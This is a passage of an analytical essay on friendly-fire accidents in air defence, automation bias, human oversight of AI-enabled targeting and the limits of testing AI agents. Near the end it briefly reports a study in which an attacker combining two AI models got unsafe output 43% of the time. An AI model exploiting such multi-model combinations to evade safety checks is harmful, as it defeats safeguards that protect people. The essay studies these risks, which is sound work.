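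Hawley accepts parts of both theories. He calls the 2003 shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, but says that Patriot units did not, and still do not, qualify as high-reliability organisations. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence, and an investigator later told him that it "predicted everything". His position is consistent because he claims only that experts can foresee the kinds of errors that will occur. They are much worse at predicting how many errors will occur, or when.

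The inquiries' findings mostly support the high-reliability theorists. In both 2003 and 2024, officials knew about faults and left them in place, crews had the wrong training or too little of it, and units that depended on each other communicated poorly. The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown best supports Perrow, because a phantom missile, a new safety measure and an ambiguous order combined in a way that nobody seems to have considered beforehand.

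But investigators start from a known outcome and will nearly always find something that someone could have done differently. Showing that one accident was preventable does not show that every accident of that kind is. If better training and equipment cut Patriot's error rate to a tenth, the expected number of aircraft wrongly engaged over another 41,000 flights would fall from two to 0.2. Assuming errors occur independently, the chance of at least one would fall from about 86% to about 18%. That would be a large improvement, but Perrow would still be right that the risk had not gone away.

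Both theories are also difficult to refute. Normal-accident theorists can say that a system with a clean record has not run long enough, and high-reliability theorists can say that any organisation with a bad accident was not truly reliable. Carriers were one of the original examples of high reliability, yet between December 2024 and May 2025 the Truman group lost three F/A-18s, one to Gettysburg and two to accidents aboard, and the carrier also hit a merchant ship. High-reliability theorists could fairly answer that a cruiser with seven days of recent practice with its group did not meet their conditions.

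In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for a harder test of Perrow's theory. He chose the US nuclear arsenal, where the rival high-reliability theory should do well, because the stakes encouraged great care and no weapon had ever detonated by accident. He found a series of false warnings and close calls in the records, including several during the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the history better, and that luck had contributed more to the good record than officials admitted. He also found that organisations often learned little from close calls, because people had reasons to hide or excuse them.

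The same obstacle to learning appears in the air-defence cases. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with Patriot in 1991, but the Army kept the automatic mode. After the Gettysburg incident, an account by one of the aircrew appeared on social media. Investigators found that the airmen were upset because they saw no action to prevent another such incident.

### Backups that cause accidents

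High-reliability theorists value redundancy, which means that several people or devices can catch the same error. Sagan argues that redundancy can also cause accidents. One of his examples is a B-52 bomber that the US Air Force kept in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, partly so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons crashed a few miles from the base. A nuclear explosion there could have looked like the attack that the aircraft was supposed to confirm.

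Sagan describes three ways in which backups go wrong, and each has a counterpart in the air-defence cases. Backups may fail together, as the computer's classification and the crew's IFF check did with the Tornado. People may relax because they expect someone else to notice a problem. This may plausibly have happened in the Gettysburg case, where many people could have objected but few did so firmly, though noise and confusion may explain this just as well.

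Extra protection may also encourage people to take greater risks. After the Tornado's loss, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode, which they might have switched off if they couldn't have kept the launchers on standby. The safeguard then depended on everyone remembering what "ready" meant.

Backups are still useful, especially when they use different information from the first check. A call to someone who knew the planned return flights might have saved the Tornado, because that person's knowledge did not depend on the aircraft's IFF.

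### What the record of other units shows

The US Navy's submarines are the strongest evidence that an organisation can prevent accidents. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. After the last loss, USS Thresher, it introduced a strict inspection and certification programme called SUBSAFE. The only submarine it has lost since is USS Scorpion, in 1968, which did not have the certification. But SUBSAFE deals with a known danger, water entering the hull, and inspectors can examine a submarine in port for as long as they need. An air-defence crew must judge unfamiliar objects within a minute while an enemy tries to confuse them.

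Air-defence units have a worse record. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of human operators in air defence, examines the Patriot cases and the shooting down of three airliners. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's system had correctly recorded it climbing. Trusting the system more would have helped the crew. The Patriot crews made the opposite mistake in 2003 by trusting their system too much.

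In January 2020, Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed all 176 people aboard. According to Iran's investigators, the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it, so the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction. They tried and failed to reach their commanders, then fired. Ukraine and Canada have criticised this account as incomplete. If it is accurate, the crew, like the one that hit the Tornado, had false information, poor contact with other units and very little time.

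Shootdowns alone give a misleading picture, because engagements that go well attract less attention. By December 2024 the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times, and more than 30 of the Navy's ships had taken part in sustained fighting in the region. Published accounts of that campaign record only one US friendly-fire shootdown, by the Gettysburg. A fair comparison with Patriot's two in eleven, which looks much worse, would require knowing how many times each force fired, how many friendly aircraft were nearby, and how many near misses went unreported.

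Scharre used Perrow's theory in 2016 to argue that testing and training can make failures of autonomous weapons rarer but can't eliminate them. He also argued that requiring a person's approval adds slack to a tightly coupled system and can stop one error from turning into many. The cases support his first claim better than his second. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute of slack, but their IFF check only repeated one the computer had already made. In the F/A-18 case, a single order removed the slack. On Gettysburg, people made each decision, and the crew still launched a second missile within about a minute of the first.

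### Safety and reliability

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects to both theories because she thinks they confuse reliability with safety. A system can meet its specification every time and still cause unacceptable harm. The Defense Science Board wrote that Patriot battalions "operated reliably", and when a Patriot hit the Tornado, the computer, the crew and the missile all did roughly what the Army had prepared them to do. A more dependable missile would only have been more certain to destroy the Tornado, and a jammed launcher would have prevented the shootdown.

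Leveson and her colleagues also question the examples behind high-reliability theory. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. In their view, the controllers' good record owes much to this looser coupling in the system's design, as well as to alert staff. Perrow's pessimism also has a weakness, because he treats complexity and tight coupling largely as fixed features of a technology, when engineers can sometimes change them.

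Her alternative is to decide which situations must never arise, then have equipment, procedures and management each help prevent them. For Patriot, one such rule might be that a battery never fires at anything on a published return route unless someone outside the battery confirms that it is hostile. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for a similar reason. A corridor can work without the aircraft's IFF, but only if every battery knows where it is and pilots keep to it. An enemy who discovered the corridor could send missiles along it, and the delay in firing could leave the batteries too little time to respond.

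## How reliable is a human overseer as a safeguard?

The value of a rule that someone outside the battery must confirm a target depends on how likely that person is to catch the computer's mistake. Sometimes the chance is good, as in an incident Scharre recounts from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E aircraft set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. One crew launched a guided weapon at coordinates from headquarters and steered it remotely, using an infrared camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steering the weapon turned it into an empty field. The recording later clearly showed a church and no identifiable radar.

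The camera gave the crew a correct picture of the target that did not depend on the coordinates. They also understood the weapon well enough to know that it would still respond, had the authority to abandon the attack, and had about nine seconds to do it. Without any one of these, they would probably have hit the church.

Human overseers often have some of what they need to intervene successfully, but not all of it. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was flying normally, and within eleven seconds the pilots had correctly identified the loss of airspeed readings. They had full authority and several minutes to act, but they misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people aboard died. Scharre blames this partly on poor displays and on automation whose workings the crew could not see.

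Commanders may also give up oversight deliberately. UNIDIR points out that a commander might value radio silence, which helps to surprise an enemy, more than an operator's ability to watch a weapon and shut it down.

### Damage potential

Scharre's case for keeping a person involved does not assume that the person will prevent the first error. Operators often learn that a machine is failing only after it has done something wrong, but they can still limit what happens next. Damage potential, his measure of the harm done before correction, also depends on a weapon's rate of fire, ammunition and range. In the simplest case it is

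harm per engagement × engagements per minute × minutes until correction,

up to the point where the ammunition runs out. Halving the delay therefore helps as much as halving the harm from each shot.

Scharre adds that militaries should add up this figure across all weapons of the same type, because they probably share any software fault. A gun that fires every two seconds makes about five wrong engagements in the ten seconds its supervisor needs to stop it. If twenty such guns develop the fault together and one switch stops them all, they make about 100. If the supervisor must stop them one at a time, taking ten seconds for each, the last gun fires for 200 seconds and the total is 1,050.

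The means of stopping a weapon can also fail. Crews of today's supervised weapons are mostly on the same ship, base or vehicle as the weapon, so they can disable it by hand. A distant supervisor relies on a communications link and software, and an enemy who has corrupted the weapon may also have disabled the stop command. Designers must also choose whether a weapon that loses contact stops firing or continues, and if it continues, its supervisor can no longer stop it.

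Ukrainian drone pilots face a version of this problem because jamming often cuts their video near the target. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar reports that hit rates rise from 10–20% to about 70–80% when software steers the last part of the flight. The software also does the hardest flying for the pilot. But a pilot who has lost the video can't notice a steeple and turn away, and the hit rate doesn't measure whether the pilot chose the right target.

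### When person and machine share a mistake

Suppose a machine recommends 10,000 attacks and 200 of them (2%) are wrong. An operator who catches 90% of the errors stops 180 and lets 20 through, which lowers the error rate to 0.2%.

That calculation assumes that the operator can see what the machine got wrong. If the operator instead sees the same false information as the machine in 60% of the errors and catches none of those, 120 errors get through. The operator still catches 90% of the other 80, so 8 more get through. The total is 128, or 1.28%, more than six times the first estimate. The 120 are common-cause errors, like the one in the Patriot crew's IFF check before they fired on the Tornado.

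Training the operator to look harder would barely help, because catching all of the other 80 errors would still leave 120 wrong attacks. If a separate source of information reduced the proportion of errors the operator shares with the system from 60% to 30%, the total would fall to 74 with no improvement in vigilance.

A trial could easily overestimate how well operators catch errors. If evaluators put wrong labels on a screen but leave the camera image correct, they measure how well operators catch errors they can see. They might record a 90% success rate and apply it to combat, where the image can be out of date or the aircraft's IFF can fail.

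Operators also reject correct recommendations. If the operator here wrongly refuses 2% of the 9,800 correct attacks, that adds 196 mistakes. Wrong attacks still fall from 200 to 128, but total mistakes rise from 200 to 324. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Failing to attack a supply lorry may matter little, while refusing to intercept an incoming missile may kill the people it was aimed at.

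### What experiments have found

The 90% catch rate is too high if the operator has come to rely on the machine. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computerised aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended an action that contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges were always right.

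The students made two kinds of error, both of which psychologists attribute to automation bias. They missed events because the machine gave no alert, and they took wrong actions because they followed its incorrect instructions. Students are not trained pilots, but the correct information was on the display in front of them, so these were not common-cause errors in the sense above and would occur in addition to them.

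Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered images like those from baggage scanners. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An operator checking a very accurate machine is also looking for something rare. If improving a machine cuts its error rate from 2% to 0.5%, but the operator's catch rate drops from 90% to 60% because errors are rarer, the rate of uncaught errors stays at 0.2%.

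*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. More automation clearly improved routine performance, and it reduced workload somewhat when it worked properly. But people coped worse when the automation failed, and they lost situation awareness, their grasp of what was happening and what was likely to come next. These problems were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

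The difference between displaying information and recommending an action matters for targeting software. When a display shows an object moving at 300 metres a second, the operator still has to work out what it is. She can skip that step if the software recommends firing, but she may then be unable to do it quickly when the recommendation is wrong. The meta-analysis tallied results by statistical significance, so it is more reliable on the direction of the effects than on their size.

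Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested judgments closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance was most common among those who knew a little, and it levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make operators trust a system more before they get better at judging its advice. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey, whereas soldiers who use one system every day may learn its weaknesses.

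In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants briefly saw images, judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. This happened even though they had formed an independent judgment first, which is often proposed as a cure for automation bias. However, they could not look at the images again before deciding whether to change their answer, whereas a radar operator can usually recheck the screen.

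*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them improved results when people alone outperformed the AI and worsened results when the AI was better. Decision tasks generally showed losses.

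A machine's greater accuracy does not always justify removing the person from a military system, because a safeguard that slightly worsens ordinary results can still be worth having if it prevents some of the worst ones. Most of these experiments scored average accuracy, which the operator lowered in the 10,000 attacks above while preventing 72 wrong attacks. Experiments with a few dozen decisions per person also rarely include the unusual, disastrous case for which people want a human present.

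### Waiting for approval

An overseer who would make the right decision with enough time may not get it. Suppose one reviewer needs a minute on average to check a recommendation, and recommendations arrive at random. If review times also vary randomly in the usual textbook way, the mean time from arrival to clearance is

1/(capacity − arrival rate),

with both rates measured per minute. The reviewer's capacity is one a minute. At 0.5 arrivals a minute, clearance takes 2 minutes on average. At 0.9 it takes 10 minutes, and at 0.99 it takes 100.

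The delay rises so steeply because random arrivals come in clumps, and a reviewer who is busy 99% of the time has almost no spare time to clear a backlog. The 100-minute figure is a long-run average that takes weeks of steady traffic to develop, but much shorter delays also matter. If a recommendation is useless after ten minutes, fewer than 1% expire at 0.5 arrivals a minute, but 37% do at 0.9.

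At 0.99 arrivals a minute, a second reviewer would cut the average delay from 100 minutes to about 1.3. Having the lone reviewer spend 50 seconds on each case instead of 60 would help almost as much, cutting the delay to less than five minutes. An overloaded reviewer therefore has a strong reason to shorten each check slightly. Waiting times will then improve, but the reviewer will miss more errors, which nobody can observe directly.

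Human checks on targets have reportedly become very short in recent wars. Officers told the Israeli magazine *+972* that early in the Gaza war they spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by the Lavender system, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, relays the magazine's finding that they often acted as a "rubber stamp" although the system was wrong in up to 10% of cases. This check could catch a woman wrongly marked as a fighter but would miss nearly every male civilian marked by mistake. The Israeli military has disputed that it uses AI to identify militants.

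The speed of the campaign against Iran raised the same worry. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Military Times. Checking each target for half an hour would have taken more than 500 hours of work, or at least 21 people working nonstop for the full 24 hours. On the first day, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating says the cause was probably outdated data in the targeting system.

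But planners can check a list of fixed targets long before a war, so the pace of the strikes does not prove that anyone rushed the checks. US Central Command did review targets in advance, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that it is unclear whether anyone used a further, optional vetting process. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates were based on old intelligence that did not show the school. If so, even a careful reviewer with the same file would have approved the target. More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to check other sources, such as a recent photograph.

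### The Chinese ship

A machine's error can pass through several people, as a case involving no autonomous weapon shows. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported on CNN on 18 September that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

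An analyst at a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. According to Report (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency that summarised CNN's story, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Officials prepared to intercept the ship, but shortly before the operation they looked more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced the report, and cancelled the operation.

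Some parts of the story have less evidence behind them than others. Four anonymous sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and one of those two and another source said aircraft were in the air. Only one source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Central Command did not immediately comment, according to AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

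Three Democratic senators have since asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* points out that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

If CNN's account is right, officials trusted the chatbot's answer largely because it was in a familiar military template, which made it look like the work of an analyst who had weighed the sources. Readers know to be wary of an answer they receive directly from a chatbot. Adding more readers would not have helped while all of them relied on the same document. Officials discovered the problem by checking where the claim had come from.

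Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. He may be right, but he acknowledges that nobody outside knows exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. The analyst might have trusted it too much, or had doubts but no time to pursue them. Officials told CNN that AI was adding to the pressure on analysts to work faster, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to accept the tools' output without enough scrutiny. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that poor analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the information came from.

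Supporters of human oversight can fairly say that people stopped the operation. How reassuring that is depends on why officials took a second look, which is unclear from the published accounts. If the military always traces a report's sources before boarding a foreign ship, the safeguard worked, though later than anyone would like. But officials may have checked only because one of them happened to be curious, in which case the outcome was luck.

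### What Petrov knew

The best-known example in favour of a human check is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. The satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov reported a false alarm, and he was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in his place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do."

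Petrov had no better view of the missile fields than the computer, but he could use context to judge its warning. He reasoned that the United States would hardly begin a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew that the system was new and distrusted it, and ground radar showed nothing. A programmer could have written a rule about small attacks, but only by anticipating this situation. The strongest reason to keep people involved is that they can use knowledge nobody thought to give the machine.

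His reasoning could have failed with a different fault. If the satellites had reported 500 missiles, the size of the attack would have made the warning more believable instead of less. A similar false warning occurred in the United States in November 1979, when a training scenario got into the live warning system and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and found that none had detected a missile. Their check would have worked for a false attack of any size because it used other sensors.

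We also can't estimate a success rate from a single success. Petrov later said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues would probably have reported an attack. If he was right, the reliability of the Soviet safeguard that night depended on which officer was on duty.

### When a person helps

Scharre warns that operators with unwarranted trust in a machine are in the loop "in name only". His preferred model is C-RAM, a gun system that protects American bases from rockets and mortar shells. Its computer tracks friendly aircraft and blocks fire into the sectors around them, which it can do more precisely than a person. An operator then confirms that each target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

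This division of work uses the strengths of both the operator and the computer, but the operator's check adds most when she has information besides the radar track the computer has already classified, such as a flight schedule or a call from the control tower. She also needs enough time to use that information. Scharre concedes that in very fast chess, a human partner adds nothing to a computer and may introduce errors, and he compares this to defence against a mass missile attack.

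UNIDIR's 2016 paper is more sceptical of the whole approach. It criticises the "substitution myth", the belief that automation simply takes over part of a person's work. In practice, the person gains the new job of working out what the machine is doing and when to step in. Surprises are likely, according to the paper, when a machine acts without immediate direction, its user doesn't fully understand how it works, and it gives little feedback about what it is doing or will do next. A supervisor of an autonomous weapon could easily face all three conditions at once.

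The paper repeats Sagan's concern that safeguards encourage risk-taking, which could make a weak check do more harm than none. In the example of 10,000 attacks, a commander who believes that the operator stops 90% of errors might use the weapon twice as often. If the operator actually stops only 36%, as in the case with shared information, wrong attacks would rise from 200 without an operator to 256 with one. This example is hypothetical and assumes that the commander would have been more cautious without the operator. One of CNN's sources said that current policy gave "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

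Distinguishing between preventing an error and stopping its repetition resolves much of the disagreement. Before the first shot, a person who has the same false information as the machine is a poor safeguard, as UNIDIR and Keating fear. The shot then produces new information, such as a pilot's radio call or a patrol's report of a wrecked bus, and the operator can stop the machine even if she approved the attack. Scharre makes this argument about the Patriot cases, where people failed to prevent individual mistakes but kept them from multiplying. The argument holds only if the information arrives before the next engagement. A weapon that fires once an hour usually leaves enough time, but the guns that fire every two seconds do not. Being able to stop a second mistake offers no protection when the first is a catastrophe, such as a nuclear launch.

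People also oversee a machine better once they have learned to recognise its failures. Richard and colleagues expect recognising them to become harder with AI agents, which keep memories, choose their own sources and pass tasks to each other. An agent's behaviour may change from one month to the next without any announcement, so an operator's experience of when to doubt it can go out of date. They warn that oversight "cannot be assumed from the mere presence of an operator". They add that evaluators need to know how well a system performs before they can judge whether an operator trusts it too much or too little.

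## Why do tests of the parts not settle how the whole will behave?

Evaluators usually test each part of a complex system alone, then a few parts connected together, and finally the whole. At each later stage, they rely on the earlier results and look only for the effects of the new connections.

Staged testing relies on two conditions. First, a part's behaviour alone must be a reliable guide to its behaviour in the system. As Richard and colleagues point out, staged testing has never assumed that the two are identical, but any differences must be small, and testers must be able to trace them to a particular connection. Second, testers must know how the parts affect one another, so that they can work out what the whole will do.

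In the hypothetical air-defence case, both radars would have passed if tested separately, but their combined reports led the battery to fire on a friendly aircraft.

People have often made up for gaps between systems that were tested separately. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a guide for US military testers, explain that the armed forces test each system for its own function and train people to make the systems work together. For example, an officer who notices that two displays show different information can phone someone to check. Porter and colleagues argue that this arrangement breaks down when machines interact directly with each other.

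### Too many combinations

Suppose a system has ten components, each with five modes, such as off, standby, searching, tracking and fault. The components can be in 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations of modes. Testing them all at one a minute, day and night, would take more than 18 years. Timing adds many more cases, since an operator could switch on the ten components in 3,628,800 different orders. The Amazon outage of October 2025 happened only because one program ran unusually late while another ran at normal speed.

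Testers can save a great deal of work by covering pairs of components. Ten components with five modes each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of modes, for a total of 1,125. Each test covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. But a failure may require three components to be in particular modes at the same time. There are 15,000 of these three-way combinations, and 40 tests can cover at most 4,800 of them, or 32%. Similarly, Porter and colleagues expect that testing autonomous systems two at a time will not be enough, because the way two systems interact can change how a third behaves.

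The huge number of combinations would matter less if testers could take a representative sample. A pollster can estimate a country's opinions from about a thousand people, however large the country is. Similarly, if 1% of the situations a system encounters in service cause a failure, a random sample of 300 situations from that service has a 95% chance of including at least one that causes a failure.

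A pollster can sample from a list of voters, but to sample situations the same way, testers would need to know how often each one will arise in service. Sparrow and colleagues think testers probably won't know this for autonomous systems, even without an adversary. An adversary makes sampling harder still by looking for the situations that cause failures.

In February 2007, six F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications when their computers crashed at the International Date Line. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, says the software apparently could not handle the sudden change of date. The aircraft got home safely. Thousands of flights over the continental United States would not have revealed the fault, because none would have crossed the line.

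### Failures too rare to show up in tests

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this drops to 5% when np is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about

3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. It takes about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

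In 2003, Patriot batteries wrongly engaged about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 coalition flights. Showing beforehand that the rate was lower than that would have taken about 60,000 flights without a mistake, more than the coalition flew in the whole invasion.

Some safety requirements are much stricter. According to Sparrow and colleagues, militaries field systems containing explosives after analyses have put the chance of a catastrophic failure below 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Showing this by direct testing would take 3 million to 30 million trials without a failure, so analysts argue from other evidence.

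Testers can estimate how often a system will fail by multiplying the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a bomb can explode by accident only if three safety locks fail together, and 300 clean trials of each lock show that it fails less than 1% of the time. If the locks fail independently, the chance that all three fail is below 0.01³, or 1 in a million. Testers can reach that figure with 900 trials of the locks instead of 3 million trials of the whole bomb.

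But if a fire disables all three locks on one occasion in 10,000, the true failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated rate. Each lock could still easily pass its 300 trials. The calculation needs so few trials only because it assumes that the locks fail independently, and testing one lock at a time can't check that assumption.

### Trials that are not independent

Independence between trials can also fail. Suppose testers carry out 1,000 runs in ten batches of 100, with one day and one crew for each batch. Runs in the same batch share the same weather, crew and equipment settings, so their results are somewhat alike. If n is the total number of runs, m is the number in each batch, and ρ is the correlation between runs in a batch, the equivalent number of independent runs is approximately

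n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.1, this gives 1,000/10.9, so the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 92 independent ones. The formula assumes batches of equal size and the same correlation between any two runs in a batch. It is designed for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide for rare failures, but it suggests that 1,000 runs without a failure would show that the failure rate is below about 3%, rather than 0.3%.

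More runs on the same ten days would barely help. Even 10,000 runs would be only about as informative as 99 independent ones. If the testers spread the original 1,000 runs over 100 days, with ten runs a day, those runs would be about as informative as 526 independent ones.

Testers can easily miss this correlation if they look at only one batch. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software in teams, found drift in the agents' messaging between sessions but none within batches. Ten runs in one session might therefore agree closely and still differ from ten runs made a week later.

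The study ran each configuration ten times. Under a rule set in advance, 93 of the 172 configurations needed more runs, mostly because measures of how the agents interacted varied so much. The researchers added none, partly because their main comparisons combined many configurations. That is reasonable for comparing averages, but someone who must approve a single configuration can't rely on results from the others in the same way.

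Steps within a run are even less independent, because each step affects the next. Richard and colleagues imagine two military staffs that give the same AI planning system the same problem and get different plans, although neither staff made a mistake. A small difference early in planning can change everything that follows, so twenty steps of one plan can't count as twenty separate trials.

### The tested system changes

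Suppose a team can run 100 trials a day, so that 30,000 trials take 300 days. If developers update the software every 90 days, no version gets more than 9,000 trials. Even if a version never failed, the trials would show only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 3,000.

Earlier trials may still count if the update could not have affected the result, but this is hard to establish when the parts interact. Porter and colleagues recommend repeating old tests after a change, but see "no clear path forward" to doing this thoroughly, cheaply and quickly. New hardware can also cause trouble, because a neural network tuned closely to one sensor may do very well in tests and then adapt poorly when engineers replace the sensor.

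Weapons that keep learning in service would be even harder to certify. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (2026) argues that a certificate describes a weapon at one point in time, so it means less as the weapon learns. An enemy could also feed the weapon misleading data. So far this is mostly a concern about future weapons. The article describes two reported drone attacks in Ukraine but says that neither involved learning from battlefield data.

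Stored memory can change a system's behaviour even when its software and trained model stay fixed. Richard and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that maintains a picture of nearby ships and aircraft for successive officers on watch. It passes on its own inferences and actual observations without labelling them, so the next officer can't tell them apart. The software version hasn't changed, so the usual procedures don't call for a new test. Clearing the memory would restore the system that testers examined, but the officers would lose the continuous picture they wanted.

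Operators' behavior also changes. A crew that checks every recommendation carefully during a two-week trial may check far fewer after six months without finding a mistake.

Researchers have paid little attention to how long test results stay valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers relevant to validating AI agents, placing 105 under behaviour and only 14 under validity over time. It did not assess the papers' quality, so these counts don't measure how much researchers have established.

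### The missing partner

Testing an interaction requires both sides, and one is often unavailable. Porter and colleagues note that the United States can't use Chinese stealth fighters and their pilots in tests, so American F-22s or F-35s play the enemy. Human pilots flying against them can easily pretend that an F-35 is hostile, but an autonomous fighter may have no way to do so. If it doesn't fire, testers may be unable to tell whether it malfunctioned or correctly recognised a friendly aircraft.

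Even testing against an exact copy of the enemy's aircraft would not be enough without its software, because how a feedback loop behaves depends on the rules on both sides. With the $23 million book, someone who knew only bordeebook's pricing rule could have worked out that prices would climb against any rival that charged more than about 79% of bordeebook's price, but not whether such a rival existed.

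Allies may also be unavailable for testing. Richard and colleagues describe a coalition in which each country's AI system has its own secrecy rules, rules of engagement and chain of command. When another country joins, the combined system differs from the one testers examined.

Similar difficulties arise within one country's forces. Porter and colleagues expect many AI programmes to be secret, so anyone who tests them together would need clearance for all of them. If an Air Force system causes an Army system to misbehave, each service will want the other to fix the problem. A new system may work well itself but create situations that an older one was never trained to handle, so the older systems need testing again whenever a new one is added.

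### Eight assumptions behind military tests

To find out what established tests take for granted, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mainly from US, British and NATO military organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, counting an assumption only if the description stated or directly implied it. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They arrived at eight assumptions and concluded that AI agents weaken all of them.

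| Assumption | What testers take for granted | What weakens it in AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test samples | Agents devise new sequences of actions during a task |
| Known inputs | They can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| Fixed connections | The set of connected tools and platforms stays representative | New tools and agents can join after deployment |
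| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
| Current evidence | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour without a declared change |
| Stable objective | The objective stays fixed from test design through use | Agents reorder priorities as circumstances change |
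| Composability | Parts behave similarly once connected, and their interactions are known | Agents exchange messages that nobody specified in advance |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to intervene | Agents delegate tasks, adapt and act quickly |

The assumption of bounded behaviour is easy to overlook. Suppose a planning system proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes to move the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before that attack begins. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and test only the harmless one.

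For composability, Richard and colleagues describe four ways in which a group of agents can defeat tests of its members:

- **Emergence:** the group behaves in a way that testers can't trace to any one agent.
- **Joint inconsistency:** each agent's output is valid alone but contradicts the others. For example, a supply plan and a strike plan may both be sound but assume different dates.
- **Propagation:** a mistake gains authority as agents pass it on.
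- **Configuration:** the way the agents are connected affects the result as strongly as the agents themselves.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested attacks on two AI models separately and in combination. Each model complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but an attacker who used both together got unsafe output 43% of the time. This shows that two models can pass separate safety tests and still be unsafe together. The attacker combined the models deliberately, so the 43% figure does not predict how often a military team of agents would fail.

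In principle, a theory could specify when testing agents individually is enough to guarantee how a group will behave. *AgentAssay* (2026), which presents a method for testing AI agents whose results vary between runs, says such a theory would greatly reduce the cost of testing but leaves it to future work.

### Testing the whole instead

Richard and colleagues warn that tests of the complete system may be too imprecise to detect the effects that matter. As evidence, they say that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating AI agents had effects smaller than the systems' own variation between runs, but the study they cite supports a narrower conclusion.

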